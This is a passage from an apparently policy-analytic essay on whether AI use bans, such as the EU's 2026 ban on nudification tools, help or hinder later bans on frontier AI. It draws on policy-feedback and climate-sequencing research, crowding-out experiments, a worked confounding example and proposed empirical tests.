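| Firms' adjustment | Broken if the use ban binds other firms | Broken | Intact |

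These entries are judgements, and some depend on the particular use ban. No single difference breaks all five channels, and none breaks the regulator channel, so a sceptic who relies on only one difference has more to explain than one who relies on all three.

### Pensions, solar power and later politics

Political scientists call the effect of a past policy on later politics "policy feedback". Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes two main ways it works. A policy gives some people money, jobs or powers, and with them the means and the motive to defend it. It also changes what officials and voters believe about government.

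Social Security, the American state pension created in 1935, had both effects. It gave retired people a regular payment to protect, and Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that it helped make them unusually active in politics. But the United States had earlier paid generous pensions to Civil War veterans, and politicians used them to buy votes. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that this corruption made reformers in the early twentieth century wary of public pensions for the elderly. A first policy can therefore discredit the next one if people think it went badly.

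Pierson's reasoning implies that most use bans should have weak effects on later politics. They pay nobody, and an employee may never know that a law stops the company's cameras from analysing her face. Regulators and campaigners have the most to defend, but there are few of them.

Research on climate policy describes how an easy measure can make a hard one easier to pass later. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner recommend that governments support clean technology first and put a rising price on carbon later. Early support makes the technology cheaper and creates companies that profit from stricter rules. California had such companies by 2010, when the oil refiners Valero and Tesoro paid for a ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law. Clean-energy investors joined environmental groups in funding the campaign against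 it, and about three-fifths of voters rejected the measure.

*Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (Pahle et al., 2018) lists four kinds of barrier that an early policy can lower. The table shows what a typical use ban does to each one.

| Barrier to the stricter policy | How early climate policy lowered it | Does a use ban lower it for a frontier ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Germany's guaranteed prices for solar power enlarged the market and helped to make panels cheap | No, because giving up emotion recognition doesn't make it cheaper to give up better general-purpose models |
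| Opposition from those who lose | New clean-energy companies campaigned against the oil refiners | Hardly, because no new industry profits from a frontier ban |
| Weak institutions | California's smog agency took on greenhouse gases | Partly, through trained staff and legal powers |
| Fear that other countries will free-ride | Cheap panels gave other countries their own reason to cut emissions | No |

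A use ban helps with only one of the four barriers, probably not the one blocking a frontier ban. Public funding for devices that monitor AI chips, which Barnett recommends, would fit the climate pattern better because the devices' makers would profit from a frontier ban and governments could check on their rivals more cheaply. Sequencing also takes years, a serious drawback if frontier bans are becoming harder to pass.

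The climate evidence comes largely from places such as Germany and California, whose voters cared about the environment before the first subsidy. These places might have eventually adopted strict policies even without the easy ones.

### Experiments on crowding out

An easy measure can also make people less willing to accept a hard one, an effect known as crowding out. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested for it in six experiments published in 2019. The easy measure was a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out, and the hard one was a carbon tax of 40 dollars a ton. In three experiments, some participants could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The other three varied the order in which participants considered the two policies. The table shows how many chose the tax, with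 or without the nudge.

| Participants and set-up | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support for the tax with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people recruited online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, same test repeated | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, with the tax's costs spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people, costs spelled out, in a later experiment | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people, costs spelled out, but with a nudge to save for retirement | 44% | 44% |
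| 321 graduates of a public policy school, asked about the tax either before or after the nudge | 76% | 59% |

The drops in the second and third rows are small enough that chance could explain them. The others are larger, and the last row suggests that training in public policy doesn't protect people from the effect. In another experiment, support for the tax was 70% among people asked about it first and 60% among those asked about the nudge first. It was 72% among people who considered the nudge first but also learned how little it would achieve.

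In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Seth Werfel surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan. People randomly chosen to report how they had saved energy since the Fukushima nuclear accident were less likely to support a carbon tax, and the effect was larger among those who had done more. Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown ran a similar experiment in the agricultural sector, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022). Thinking about small energy savings also reduced support for national climate policy there, according to Scoop's *Advocating household climate actions reduces support for more effective policy*.

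The effect doesn't appear in every study. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that focusing on personal behaviour rarely reduced Americans' support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. A 2019 meta-analysis by Alexander Maki and colleagues found that, on average, encouraging one kind of green behaviour had almost no effect on support for policy. These results count against Werfel's finding more than against the nudge experiments, which offered people a rival policy rather than reminding them of their own good deeds.

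The retirement nudge is the most informative case for AI. It left support for the carbon tax unchanged because it addressed a different problem. If voters see face scanning at work and superintelligence as separate problems, banning the first should not reduce support for banning the second. It should not increase that support much either, since voters would have no reason to treat the first ban as a precedent. If they see both as parts of one problem called "AI", the first ban could make the second seem either normal or unnecessary. Campaigners who use "red lines" for both are encouraging voters to see a single problem, which makes carry-over and crowding out both more likely.

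Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Campaigners could say that a use ban is a first step and that it does nothing about superintelligence. That may keep voters from feeling that the problem is solved. But a company that would have ignored a ban on emotion recognition has a reason to fight it once campaigners describe it as the first step towards banning the company's main product.

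None of these experiments involved AI, and their participants made hypothetical choices in a single sitting. Unlike a ban, a nudge also forbids nothing. But for most voters, a ban on social scoring resembles the nudge in the relevant way, because it appears to deal with a problem and places no burden on them.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU added to its list of use bans in 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed amending the AI Act to make it easier for businesses to comply. The proposal contained no new prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Then Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, produced sexualised pictures of real people, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. In March 2026 the Council amended its negotiating position to ban "nudification" tools, which use AI to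 make people in photographs appear naked. The Parliament added a similar ban to its own position.

Hardly any legislator wanted to defend AI nudifiers. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, calls the ban one of the most widely supported measures in the package. Some members of the European Parliament were victims themselves; a German think tank linked fifty of them to pornographic deepfakes, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

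Even so, the ban nearly stalled over unrelated issues. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that talks on the whole package collapsed in the spring because negotiators could not agree on rules for machinery and medical devices. They reached a deal on 7 May. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, as saying the EU had "drawn a red line".

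The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two points to Article 5, one on realistic intimate or sexually explicit material showing an identifiable person who has not consented, and one on child sexual abuse material. Providers may not market a system intended to produce either. They also may not market a system without reasonable safeguards if its design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and repeatable. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material.

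The same law postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The EU expanded its prohibitions and delayed its other rules in a single vote, so legislators' willingness to ban one practice did not carry over even to stricter duties on related uses of AI.

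The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). On the same day, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The Commission's guidelines on the new bans were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

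The ban took effect before enforcement was ready. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators for the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. If the sites stay online, voters could conclude that prohibitions on AI don't work, much as reformers came to distrust public pensions because of Civil War pensions.

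### What the new ban could pass on

The legislators took care not to turn this use ban into a capability ban. According to its preamble, the regulation "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority likewise told Soares that the rule concerns a system's purpose and use, "not the technology itself". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it", but the text does not do that. Bikini images like those that started the outrage could remain legal, according to MOPO's *EU-Verbot für sexualisierte Deepfake-KI bekommt grünes Licht* (2026).

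Yet the wording goes further towards regulating capabilities than the original eight prohibitions. The test is what a system's training and capabilities make foreseeable "without requiring significant technical modification", and whether safeguards reliably prevent it. A drafter could reuse that test for systems that help design biological weapons or copy themselves without permission. This would resemble the behavioural red lines that the OECD.AI essay describes, but a frontier ban would still need a separate rule on training.

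The ban can also apply to companies that a frontier ban would restrict. It covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards, which can include general-purpose image generators as well as dedicated nudification apps. Entrevue reports that Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about safeguards. Developers can comply by cleaning training data, training models to refuse requests and filtering outputs. Complying would get them used to a legal limit, but it would also let them argue against a frontier ban by claiming that safeguards make a powerful model safe enough.

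The regulation strengthened the regulator channel the most. It gives the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order a company to give it access to such a system, inspect premises, appoint outside experts, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Its staff could therefore gain experience overseeing the same developers that a frontier ban would cover. However, the office may use information it collects with these powers only to enforce the AI Act. If a frontier ban passed as a separate law, the same staff could enforce it, but they could not use that information.

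The coalition behind the nudification ban also protected the Act's rules for AI models. *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools*, a statement by the Greens/EFA group in the Parliament, says that industry lobbying had endangered the ban and that the final deal kept the rules for models such as ChatGPT. The Greens have an interest in presenting the deal as their success, but even by their account, the coalition preserved developers' existing duties and did not seek to ban any models.

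In the same spring that the European Parliament was about to ban one kind of AI tool, it had an obvious occasion to ask for a ban on frontier capabilities. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model it feared would help hackers. The Parliament's internal market committee invited the company to a hearing, and 30 members from several political groups wrote to the Commission asking it to revise the EU's cybersecurity rules, Khaleej Times reports. A Commission spokesperson promised to obtain access to such models where needed. Members of the Parliament were alarmed by the model, but they asked for information and better defences rather than a ban. This is a single episode over a few weeks, and passing one ban could still affect the odds of the next over a longer period.

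An earlier use ban does seem to have made the EU's new nudification ban easier to pass. Article 5 already had a list of prohibited practices, a schedule of fines and a clause requiring regular review, so legislators needed only to add two points. But the British government announced its own nudification ban in December 2025 with no earlier list of prohibited AI practices to extend, so anger about the same abuse was apparently enough to produce a ban there. According to Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*, the British law will make it illegal to create such tools as well as to distribute them, which is stricter than the EU's version, where companies may still develop the ability.

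### Why correlation misleads

Even if places with use bans later adopt more frontier bans, that would not by itself show that the use bans helped. Legislatures that worry more about AI might pass more bans of both kinds.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose 40 of 100 legislatures are worried about AI. Use bans pass in 75% of the worried legislatures and 10% of the others, while frontier bans pass in 10% and 1%. Within each group, passing a use ban has no effect on the chance of a frontier ban.

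| | Legislatures | Expected frontier bans |
|---|---|---|
| Worried, with a use ban | 30 | 3 |
| Not worried, with a use ban | 6 | 0.06 |
| Worried, without a use ban | 10 | 1 |
| Not worried, without a use ban | 54 | 0.54 |

Of the 36 legislatures with a use ban, 3.06 (8.5%) would be expected to pass a frontier ban, compared with 1.54 (2.4%) of the 64 without one. Frontier bans are about three and a half times as common where a use ban exists, even though passing a use ban did not change the odds of passing a frontier ban. The difference arises because 30 of the 36 legislatures with a use ban are worried, compared with only 10 of the 64 without one.

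The comparison can even make use bans look helpful when they reduce the chance of a frontier ban. Suppose a use ban halves that chance, perhaps because voters think the problem is solved. Frontier bans would then pass in 5% of the worried legislatures with a use ban and 0.5% of the unworried ones. The overall rate in places with a use ban would be about 4.3%, still well above the 2.4% in places without one. A campaigner who looked only at these two rates would wrongly conclude that use bans help.

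Comparing worried legislatures only with other worried ones would remove the illusion in this example, but worry in real legislatures is harder to measure and changes over time. A scandal such as Grok's, or a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, could raise concern between the first ban and the second, and an observer might mistake its effect for an effect of the first ban.

### Evidence that would separate carry-over from shared worry

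The simplest test is to tell a random half of a survey's participants that the EU has banned social scoring and nudification tools, and then ask everyone about a ban on superintelligence. Because the groups are random, they should be equally worried at the start. Higher support among those told about the bans would suggest carry-over through public acceptance, and lower support would suggest crowding out. If about half the public supports a superintelligence ban, each group would need roughly 1,600 people to give a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Researchers could adapt Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments to run this test.

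Legislatures are harder to study because researchers can't assign laws to them at random, so the next best method is to compare close votes. A legislature that passes a use ban by one vote is probably about as worried about AI as one that rejects it by one vote, so a later difference in their support for frontier bans would be better evidence that the use ban had an effect. With no frontier bans to count, researchers would have to use a weaker sign of support, such as how many members sponsor or vote for bills like the one by Sanders and Casar. American states could provide the cases. Illinois, for example, banned AI systems from providing psychotherapy in 2025. Researchers would need many close votes, because two legislatures can differ in many other ways.

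The EU allows a different comparison because Article 5 of the AI Act applies in all 27 member states, however worried each national parliament was. Researchers could track support for a frontier ban among legislators in the less worried member states and in similar countries outside the EU, before and after the prohibitions took effect. If worry about AI explains support for both kinds of ban, and passing one has no effect on the other, support should change by about the same amount in both groups. This comparison would not fully isolate the effect of the prohibitions, because the Act also introduced duties on developers in August 2025, which may have changed opinions too.

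Each channel should also leave evidence. If legal wording carries over, frontier bills will copy definitions from use bans. If regulators matter, people who enforced the use bans will help draft or enforce the frontier rules. If coalitions matter, the same sponsors and campaign groups will back both bans, and they will include people who took no interest in frontier AI before the use ban. Support from people whom the first campaign persuaded to join the second is evidence of carry-over, unlike support from those who wanted both bans from the beginning, which is evidence of a shared worry.
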